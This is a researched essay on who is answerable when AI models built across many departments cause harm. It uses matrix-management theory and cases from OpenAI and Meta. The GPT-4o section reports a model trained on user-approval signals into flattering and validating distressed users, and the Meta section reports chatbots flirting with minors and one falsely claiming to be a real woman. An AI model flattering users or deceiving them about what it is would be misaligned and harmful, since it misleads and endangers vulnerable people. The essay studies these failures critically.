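# Who is answerable when an AI model built across many departments causes harm

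## What is a matrix organization, and how is an AI model built in one?

A matrix organization is a company or agency whose staff report both to a specialist department, such as engineering or law, and to a product or project that needs their work. Companies that build large AI models appear to work similarly. One group of researchers trains a model, another shapes how it behaves, safety staff test it, product staff try it with customers, policy and legal staff review it, and someone approves the release. If the released model harms people, several of these contributions may together be the cause. That can make it hard to say who is answerable, meaning who owes an explanation to someone entitled to demand one.

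### Two lines of command

Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, defined a matrix by its "dual or multiple managerial accountability and responsibility". One chain of command, the specialist line, runs through a discipline, and the other, the product line, runs through a project, product or client. Stuckenbruck insisted that people in a matrix answer to both managers, so an engineer who reports to one and only keeps the other informed does not work in one.

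The matrix organization developed in the American aerospace industry of the 1950s and 1960s. A very large project could have its own organization with all the skills it needed. Many others were too small for that and too complex for any one department, but top management still wanted a single point of responsibility for each. So firms appointed a project manager and ran the project across their existing departments. The matrix began partly as a way to make one person responsible for a whole project, which is a little odd given the later complaints about it.

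In a matrix, two managers have authority over the same person at the same time. A purely departmental firm has only the specialist line. Staff report to their department head, who holds the budget, and project coordinators have little or no authority, according to *2.2. Structures*, a chapter in an eCampusOntario open textbook. A purely product-based firm has only the product line. Staff report to a project manager who has almost complete control over money and people, and they have no department to return to when the project ends. A temporary cross-functional team falls between the two. The firm stays departmental but lends people to one important job under one leader, as Apple did when Steve Jobs picked engineers to build the Macintosh. Bishop's *Cross-functional project teams in functionally aligned organizations* (1999) notes that most departmental firms have had trouble fitting such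 teams into their hierarchies. The boundary between these teams and a matrix is not sharp, because project teams in a matrix also break up when the project ends.

Matrices differ in which manager has more authority, and the simplest test is who sets priorities, holds the budget and appraises the staff. In a weak matrix the department heads do all three, and the project manager is little more than a coordinator. Most matrices are weak, according to *Project managers are gaining power within matrix organizations*, an article from the Project Management Institute, a professional body. In a balanced matrix the two managers share control over staff and money, which Stuckenbruck thought probably seldom happens in practice. In a strong matrix the project manager sets the priorities and controls the budget and staffing, while the department head helps with hiring, technical expertise and professional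 development. Appraisal tends to stay with the department. Stuckenbruck observed that its head normally has the most influence over evaluations and promotions, so staff tend to see that person as the real boss even while someone else sets their deadlines.

Decisions in a matrix organization are hard to divide cleanly between the project manager and the department head. In one scheme from the management literature, which Stuckenbruck reproduced but called highly simplistic, the project manager decides what the team will do, when, why and for how much money, and the department head decides how, where and by whom. But a project manager with a deadline cannot stay out of technical choices, and a department head whose staff must do the work will care about the schedule and the price. If someone later asks who decided to do the work a certain way, it may be true that both managers did.

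### One model update, step by step

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough to follow an update through most of its stages. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the technical steps. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and fuelled their anger and doubts. The company uses "we" throughout and names no team or manager for any step. Most of the information about who reports to whom comes from the press, so any account of which unit does what is partly inference.

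The work starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Pretraining researchers decide what data to use, how large the model should be and how much computing power to use. They know roughly how capable the resulting base model is, but much less about how a later version will talk to a distressed user, since nobody has yet trained the model for conversation. An update can also start from an old base model. GPT-4o, for example, had been in ChatGPT for almost a year by April 2025. Pretraining is part of research, which at OpenAI has its own head, chief research officer Mark Chen.

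Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Staff first train it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The team's main decision is which signals to use, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and how much weight to give each. Staff also test many small adjustments independently before combining them in one model, so they may understand the individual changes better than the combination. In August 2025 OpenAI's post-training team was a research group under Max Schwarzer, according to TechBriefly (2025).

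OpenAI sets out what counts as a good response in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The process for writing it looks more like a matrix than anything else the company has described. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the staff may propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. Research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications staff all contribute, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. These people know what the company wants but not necessarily what training will produce, and OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. "Nobody can fit the full set of behaviors" in their head, the company wrote, let alone the training process and the consequences. Most contributors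 presumably still report to a home department. OpenAI also had a specialist group for ChatGPT's personality, the Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers, which it moved under Schwarzer in August 2025.

Safety staff test whether the candidate meets the company's safety bar, and what they know depends on what they test for. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception and made-up facts served mainly to track progress. OpenAI later promised to let such faults block a launch too. Staff also checked its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company tried to make those models misbehave. In-house experts also talked with each new model and formed a view of how it felt to use, which is valuable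 but hard to compare with a test score. Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the first vice president of research and safety, as TNW reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

If the candidate still looks good, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who have the old one. The measures include thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. If product staff read these results, they learn what users liked over a short period, but not whether it was good for them. The reporting line also differs here, since Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was consolidating the company's product groups under his own lead in May 2026, according to The Decoder.

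Policy and legal staff are the hardest to place in the matrix. They comment on the Model Spec. OpenAI's 2025 list of pre-launch checks includes no policy or legal review, though one may well take place. Reviewers would judge whether the model's intended behaviour, and the company's claims about it, comply with the law and company rules. They know the rules well but depend on other teams for facts about the model. In most large companies the lawyers report to a general counsel, outside both research and product.

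One person or committee holds the final decision right, the recognised authority to decide whether the model is released. They probably see summaries from every unit and little of the underlying evidence. AI companies publish procedures for releasing their riskiest models, but they may not disclose who makes the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company did not say who had made that decision.

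### How well the label fits

Public evidence doesn't establish that such a company is a matrix in the strict sense. AI companies publish few organization charts, and under Stuckenbruck's definition, individual people in a matrix must have two bosses. Press reports on OpenAI name one boss for each team, Schwarzer for post-training and Glaese for safety. They don't describe a researcher whose priorities come from a product manager and whose pay depends on a research manager. The company does resemble a matrix in that specialists in several departments contribute to one product, the product has its own executives, and some decisions need approval from many functions. But a company organized by department that consults widely would look much the same from outside.

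The structure also keeps changing. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in the July 2026 reorganization, and by mid-August the head of ethics and the chief futurist had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts broadly agree on where in the company the work is now done, but disagree on whether the team still exists.

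Evidence from other companies is thin, and it points to separation between departments more than to double reporting. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, mostly at firms that use AI rather than build the largest models. Ten complained that departments worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some described departments that each thought compliance was another department's job. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold across the industry.

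Calling AI companies matrix organizations is an interpretation, and probably a loose one. There is better evidence for the part that matters to answerability, which is that the people who build a model report to different managers, who share a boss only some way up the company. At OpenAI, the July reorganization put safety and research under one vice president, while product stayed separate.

### Blame, explanation and payment

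Suppose a chatbot tells a user to double the dose of a medicine, and the user falls ill. A tester had seen the model do this in a trial but kept quiet to avoid delaying the launch. The tester is morally responsible, meaning that they can fittingly be blamed. The executive who approved the release knew nothing about the fault but is accountable for it, and so must explain to the company's board or a regulator how it got through. A court may also hold the company liable, meaning that it has a legal duty to pay, repair the harm or accept punishment. The court may order it to compensate the user, sometimes even if nobody there deserves blame. In this example, responsibility, accountability and liability fall on different parties.

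Accountability needs the most careful definition, because people use the word for almost any kind of good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court, and it need not be the body that gave the actor its task. Consequences include fines, vetoes and public embarrassment. Bovens thought the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

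On this definition, transparency often makes accountability possible but does not amount to it. In a 2025 post on GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI frankly described its own decision to launch as "the wrong call". Reading a company's blog gives no one the power to question the people who made that decision, though a regulator who read the post might have that power.

In a true matrix, each employee has two such forums inside the company, the specialist manager and the product manager, who can each question and judge part of the employee's work. Only people near the top can judge all the contributions to a model together. Outside forums, such as regulators and courts, mostly deal with the company as a whole and may never learn that the tester in the example existed.

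## How does harm arise when every department did its part?

A company can cause harm while each of its departments does roughly what its job requires. In April 2025 OpenAI combined changes that had each looked good in testing and released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Meta trained chatbots under written rules, approved by several departments, that allowed romantic talk with children. In June 2025 OpenAI's leaders decided not to alert the police about a ChatGPT user whom Canadian police later identified as the killer of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

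The evidence is uneven. OpenAI published its own account of the flattering model, and reporters interviewed dozens of its staff. A reporter obtained Meta's rules, and a lawsuit later brought out some related internal messages. On Tumbler Ridge, the most specific claims about who decided come from people suing OpenAI, and the company denies them. Even where the facts are clear, it can be uncertain whether the division into departments caused the harm, because a company where everyone had the same boss might have done the same things under the same commercial pressure.

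### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Its most vocal users complained at once that ChatGPT now praised everything. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

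Several groups worked on the update. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, and the company kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, did best with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the group responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tried HH in conversation before the launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update.

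OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, the combined changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

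Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and three teams each make a change that moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. A team that tests only its own change finds that the honest answer still scores 6 points higher, and can truthfully report that the change was safe when tested alone. With all three changes in the same model, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher, so training teaches the model to flatter.

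The picture of harmless parts combining into a harmful whole is probably a little too simple. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH afterwards found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which sounds more like one faulty part than an unlucky combination. Staff had also tested the finished model. Their evaluations generally looked good, and so did the user trial, but none of these formal tests measured sycophancy.

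Many people at OpenAI knew about part of the problem. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The investigations team, which might have noticed distressed users, was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

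In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unwell people may simply use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it was a reason to be wary of a version that brought people back more often. OpenAI admitted that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process.

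Model Behavior had the most direct warning. A member of the group told the Times that HH felt off, and the reporters described it as too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the group opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, reporting that expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more worried about tone and style, and that some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, whoever decided on the launch may have received a weaker warning than the one Model Behavior discussed.

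Whoever held the decision right could have stopped the update. Model Behavior apparently could not, because it seems to have lacked blocking power, the authority to stop a release even if the product side objects. OpenAI described a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and wrote that it launched because of the positive signals from users. Neither OpenAI nor the Times named the person or group that made the choice.

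OpenAI answered for the decision mostly as a company, in its unsigned post of 2 May. Altman had announced the update as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality", and he later wrote on X that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Months later, Turley talked to the Times about the rush to fix the problem.

The division between departments explains part of this failure. Researchers who studied emotional reliance had no place in the release process, so the people who decided on the release had plenty of favourable numbers and only a feeling that something was wrong. A test for sycophancy could have measured the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022, while OpenAI was still developing its own. But a company may lack a test because it gave the work a low priority, and that can also happen when one person runs every department.

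The matrix structure explains less about the decision to launch. By OpenAI's account, the testers' doubts reached the people who decided, who gave more weight to users' reactions. A single boss would have faced the same choice with the same numbers. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for Turley and the product team. OpenAI later promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user trials look good. That promise changes how the company weighs evidence, and it would be just as useful in a company without a matrix.

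OpenAI's actions after the withdrawal are better evidence of commercial pressure. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had complained about flattery in "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, so the company knew GG was too flattering and still made it the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH, the withdrawn version, was in use for only a few days and can hardly account for most of these cases.

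In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model. Some users found it cold, and in October Turley warned all employees of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the attention to returning users by saying that people come back to something useful. That is fair for many users, but the number of returning users also rises when people come back because they can't stop.

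OpenAI's staff had a similar dispute in 2020 over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to offer AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The more cautious side won, unlike in 2025. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika was only one customer, whereas ChatGPT was OpenAI's main business by 2025. This supports the commercial explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also hired thousands of people in between, which makes coordination harder.

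### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta had a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", setting out what its chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters report. In one sample answer listed as acceptable, the chatbot admired the body of a user who had given their age as eight. The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

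According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Each approval was a sign-off, a unit's recorded consent to a decision or to its own part of one. Departments whose job was to look for this sort of problem had approved the standards, whereas nobody had fully examined the GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

Employees and contractors who trained Meta's chatbots used the standards largely to decide which answers they could leave uncorrected, as Horwitz explained to Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. An answer could be acceptable under the standards without being good. So a trainer who saw a chatbot flirt with a child and did nothing could have been applying the rules correctly.

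It is harder to say how much harm these passages caused. The Wall Street Journal had found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, so some chatbots were already behaving as the standards allowed. But a model can learn this behaviour from its training data without any written permission. Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook with cognitive problems, who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. He was an adult, so the passages about children do not explain his death.

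Every unit that approved the standards could in principle have known about the passages, but it is unclear whether anyone in those units read them. A lawyer may have checked a 200-page document for legal risk, and an engineer may have checked only that trainers could apply it. Staff may also have added the examples after the approvals. In a letter to Meta, Senator Ed Markey (2025) asked how the company added examples and who approved them. The answer matters because reviewers who knowingly approved the passages made a different mistake from reviewers who never saw them.

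Staff who specialised in child safety had objected to related plans much earlier. Their messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against Meta, described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic AI characters under 18 for adult users. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions unwise. Aaj English's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), another reprint of the Reuters story, includes more of the messages.

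Any of the approving departments might have stopped the passages by refusing to sign, if one refusal was enough. Public evidence doesn't settle whether it was, and it is unclear who decided to include the passages. The court messages give some evidence about a related decision, how far the chatbots could go. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision".

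These messages are all second-hand, and Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing. Some of them also support him. In February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romantic exchanges with underage characters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, made the same point and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking.

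Stone also answered publicly for the standards. He called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", said that Meta had removed them, and admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document. Senators Markey and Josh Hawley then tried to learn more. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) said he would find out who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

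Whether the matrix is to blame depends largely on whether Meta's explanation is true. If the passages were a mistake, this was a failure of divided review, in which three departments and an ethicist all signed a text that contradicted other company policies. Large organizations do write rules that conflict, and one manager who had to read and defend the whole document might have noticed the conflict. But there are reasons to doubt the explanation. Someone wrote the sample answers, explained why they were acceptable and chose 13 as the age for a stricter rule, which looks like deliberate drafting. Meta also removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

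If the permissive approach was deliberate, a single chain of command would not have helped, and the court messages suggest that it made things worse. The specialists objected, the product's leaders cited the chief executive, and the specialists lost, which is how a single chain is supposed to settle a dispute. The pressure may not have been purely commercial, since the meeting summary refers to "choice and non-censorship". Horwitz saw a strong desire in the industry to find profitable uses for AI, but said it was still unclear how digital companions would make money. Leaders may have set a permissive direction, and reviewers may then have failed to notice how far the drafters had taken it.

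### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026, and then five students and a teacher at the local school. She injured about two dozen others and killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR, 2026). OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

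The automated system passed the flagged conversations to people. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees then debated what to do. According to the lawsuits, the reviewers were the Intelligence and Investigations team. Company leaders also took part. OpenAI's legal department works with the investigators on when to report cases to the police. The plaintiffs say the global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, was also involved. OpenAI denies that the head of that team had any part in the decision.

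OpenAI's reviewers knew that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and some of them saw this as a sign of possible real violence. The police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had at one point temporarily removed guns from it. Neither group had the other's information. An alert would have told the police what the reviewers knew, but no one can know whether it would have prevented the shooting, since the police had already dealt with her and she was still free to act.

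Probably only a few people could have sent that alert. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI says its human reviewers can refer users to the police if they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. In this case, some employees urged leaders to alert the police, and the leaders decided against it. That suggests reviewers could recommend a referral but couldn't make one themselves if leaders disagreed. OpenAI could also have looked harder for a new account after it banned the old one.

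There are at least three accounts of who decided not to alert the authorities. The Journal's sources attributed the decision to "leaders" but named nobody. Fortune (2026), summarising the Journal's reporting, wrote that the dozen staff had debated whether to send an alert and decided against it, which would make it a group decision by the reviewers. The first lawsuits, which seven families filed in April 2026, place the decision above the reviewers. According to Michigan Public (2026), one alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the company's leadership chose only to deactivate the account.

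Thirty more complaints, filed in September by students, teachers and others who were at the school, are much more specific. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, under chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, then overruled the recommendation. They say Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and Altman ratified it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but don't know at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

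Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him, and he denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. At least as NPR reported his statement, he did not say who had made the decision, and he did not deny that some employees had wanted to alert the police. The Journal's sources and the plaintiffs both say that some had.

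The apology came from Altman, who wrote in an April letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newsday. The company's spokesperson would not add to it. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, then accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month, and its attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

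Here, as with HH, more senior people overruled a warning from specialists. The competing accounts lead to different views about the matrix. If the plaintiffs are right, a department with no expertise in threats overrode the department that had it. That could be a fault of structure, because the organization let people concerned with its reputation settle a question of public safety. But the plaintiffs also allege that Altman, who is the boss of everyone involved, ratified the decision, and any company has someone at the top who could do that, however it is organized.

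If Kwon is right, the matrix had little to do with it. The investigators and the lawyers, the two departments most concerned with the question, already reported to the same executive. They applied a rule and reached a decision that Altman later publicly regretted. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met the criteria for a report to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Two weeks after the shooting, the company said it had since changed its policy and would have sent the messages to the police under the new one, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). If so, a different threshold would have been enough, with no change to who reported to whom. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as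 already solved.

The commercial motive is also an allegation. The families claim that OpenAI feared an alert would "set a precedent" and oblige it to call the police whenever its staff identified a user planning violence, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. They also claim that these calls would have shown the public how often ChatGPT's users were dangerous. A company could have better reasons for not alerting the police. OpenAI says that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. With hundreds of millions of users, even a low rate of false alarms would send police to many innocent people's homes. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, blamed the lack of independent oversight, since the people who check the company's safety systems also profit from them, a problem that would exist however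 the company arranged its reporting lines.

On 5 December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers will be able to judge whether the threat looked credible and imminent in June 2025. The chats are unlikely to show whether Lehane, Kwon, Altman or the reviewers made the decision. Establishing that would take the company's internal messages or testimony from the people involved.

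## Do matrix structures really blur accountability?

Outsiders can't yet tell how much OpenAI's and Meta's structures, as opposed to commercial pressure, contributed to their failures. Management researchers have studied matrix structures since the 1970s, mostly in aerospace firms, laboratories and ordinary offices. They have decent evidence that people with several managers are less sure what those managers expect of them, but they have little that having two bosses necessarily makes the work go badly. They have almost no evidence either way on whether it leaves nobody answerable when an outsider gets hurt.

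### The charge and the defence

Critics of matrix structures start from unity of command, an old management principle under which each employee has exactly one boss. Without it, they argue, decisions suffer, responsibility disperses and accountability becomes "extremely difficult if not impossible to pin down", as the Project Management Institute (PMI) summarised their view in *Shifting gears to matrix*. This objection applies to every matrix, whereas other complaints concern only matrices that managers set up or run badly. According to PMI, some department heads share this objection, particularly after a poorly planned reorganization. Department heads lose authority when a firm adopts a matrix, so they are not neutral judges, though they may also be the first to see the confusion.

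Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, who broadly favoured the matrix, published the best-known list of its problems in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1978. Some staff recognised no boss to whom they felt responsible. The two lines of management fought for power, and in some firms decisions stalled because people wrongly thought a matrix required groups to decide everything. Davis and Lawrence thought managers could prevent or cure most of these problems. Tom Peters was more pessimistic, writing in *McKinsey Quarterly* in 1979 that the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". He and his colleagues had reviewed the literature and interviewed academics at 20 business schools, so this was more an informed judgement than a measurement.

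Only some of these complaints concern accountability. A decision that needs ten signatures will be slow, but it may leave a clear record of who agreed to it. When two managers argue openly over a release date, it may even be easier to find out what each of them wanted. Unclear authority matters most here, because nobody can sensibly question a decision-maker without knowing who had the right to decide.

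Defenders reply that a company needs both reporting lines because they guard against different mistakes. In *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, Katz and Allen (1981) described a project manager who pushes to get the product to customers and a specialist manager who pushes for technical quality and up-to-date methods. If the specialists dominate, engineers keep improving the product and it comes out late, sometimes with technology not yet proven reliable. If the project side dominates, the team may sacrifice quality to meet its budget and schedule, and may promise more than the technology can do. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts looks like a case of the project side dominating. On this view, conflict between the two managers is useful as long as neither always wins.

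### Influence in research teams

Katz and Allen tested the defence in ten organizations: two government laboratories, three non-profit firms, and five companies in aerospace, electronics and consumer goods. More than 2,000 professionals from 201 project teams answered their questionnaires, but about half of the teams had no matrix. Katz and Allen kept the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members formally reported to two managers, neither of whom was the other's boss. They published a later version of the study as a journal article in 1985.

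Team members marked on a seven-point scale which of their two bosses had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, their selection for the project, and the conduct of the whole organization. If a team's average fell near the middle of the scale, the researchers called the influence balanced. Senior managers who outranked both bosses then confidentially rated whether each team was performing above, at or below what they expected. On average, four or five of them rated each project, and they largely agreed.

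Staff saw the project manager and the specialist manager as equally influential in the organization as a whole in only 13 per cent of the projects. In almost 80 per cent, they thought the specialist manager had more say over pay and promotion. In more than half, they thought the project manager had more say over the details of the work.

A person with two bosses on the organization chart often answers to only one in practice. Katz and Allen called this a "paper matrix" and thought appearances helped create it. If both managers agree on an engineer's raise but only the department head announces it, the engineer concludes that the department head decides raises. Authority may therefore be clear to the engineer but not to a board member or regulator, who sees two bosses on the chart and questions the wrong one.

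Within projects, the evidence on performance mostly supported the defence of matrix structures. When Katz and Allen combined the answers on work, pay and staffing, the teams with balanced influence between project and specialist managers had the best ratings. The results were less consistent for each area separately. Balanced influence over the details of the work was associated with better performance, but the association fell just short of statistical significance, and who chose the staff made no difference. Projects in which specialist managers controlled pay, the usual arrangement, had the lowest ratings.

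Projects did best when staff saw the project manager as having more influence in the wider organization than the specialist manager, and worst when they saw the two as equal. Katz and Allen had expected balance to be best here too. Among projects whose manager had been in place for less than two years, the average rating out of five was 3.56 with a dominant project manager, 3.22 with a dominant specialist manager and 3.07 with neither. Staff also rated the dominant managers better at getting resources and settling conflicts with other groups. Katz and Allen suspected that knowing who would prevail outside the team made it easier for people to live with disagreement inside it.

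This supports a narrower version of the classic complaint that matrix structures blur accountability. Two managers can direct a team's work together without trouble, but the team suffers if nobody can tell which of them has the organization's backing.

Success might bring influence rather than result from it. Katz and Allen therefore looked separately at newer project managers, since someone with less than two years on a project has hardly had time to build a reputation on it. That helps, but senior executives may still have given their most promising projects to managers who were already powerful. Executives also rated teams on whether they met the executives' own expectations, so a team that shipped a dangerous product on time could have scored very well.

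Erik Larson and David Gobeli found a similar pattern when they surveyed more than 500 development projects in the late 1980s. They compared five structures, ranging from a purely departmental one to a dedicated project team. Projects controlled by department heads did worse than those in which the project manager had at least an equal share of authority. They also used internal measures of success, such as cost, schedule and technical performance.

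Firms also choose their structures, which weakens every comparison of this kind. A company may use a matrix for its most complicated projects, and because complicated projects often go wrong, the matrix would look bad. Or only well-run companies may manage to keep a matrix going, which would make it look good. PMI's *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects* lists team harmony, collaboration between departments and a match between people's abilities and the work among the factors that matter. A project with all of these would probably do well under most structures.

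A computer simulation avoids this problem because the researchers decide which structure each imaginary firm gets. Levinthal and Workiewicz (2018), in *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, built one because earlier studies of real firms had produced conflicting findings. They compared how well three structures adapted to problems of varying complexity: a hierarchy in which each subordinate has one boss, a form in which subordinates have no direct boss, and a form in which they have several. Some of the problems were "nearly decomposable", meaning that they split into parts that are mostly, but not entirely, independent. Training an AI model may be a problem of this kind, as the GPT-4o update suggests, so the simulation can help explain when several bosses might coordinate such work better than one. But it models how well organizations adapt and leaves out regulators, victims and lawyers,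 so it has little bearing on who answers for a harm.

### Clear expectations and answerable people

The best recent evidence on unclear roles comes from *Revisiting the matrix organization* (Bazigos and Harter, 2016), which combines a Gallup survey with research by the consultancy McKinsey. In April 2015, Gallup questioned 3,956 full-time employees in the United States and classed 84 per cent of them as working in a matrix to some extent. This was a generous count, because most of them served on more than one team only on some days, and others worked on several teams every day but reported mainly to one manager. Only the 17 per cent whom Gallup called "supermatrixed" worked on several teams every day and reported to different managers, so they are the only group that clearly meets Stuckenbruck's requirement of two bosses.

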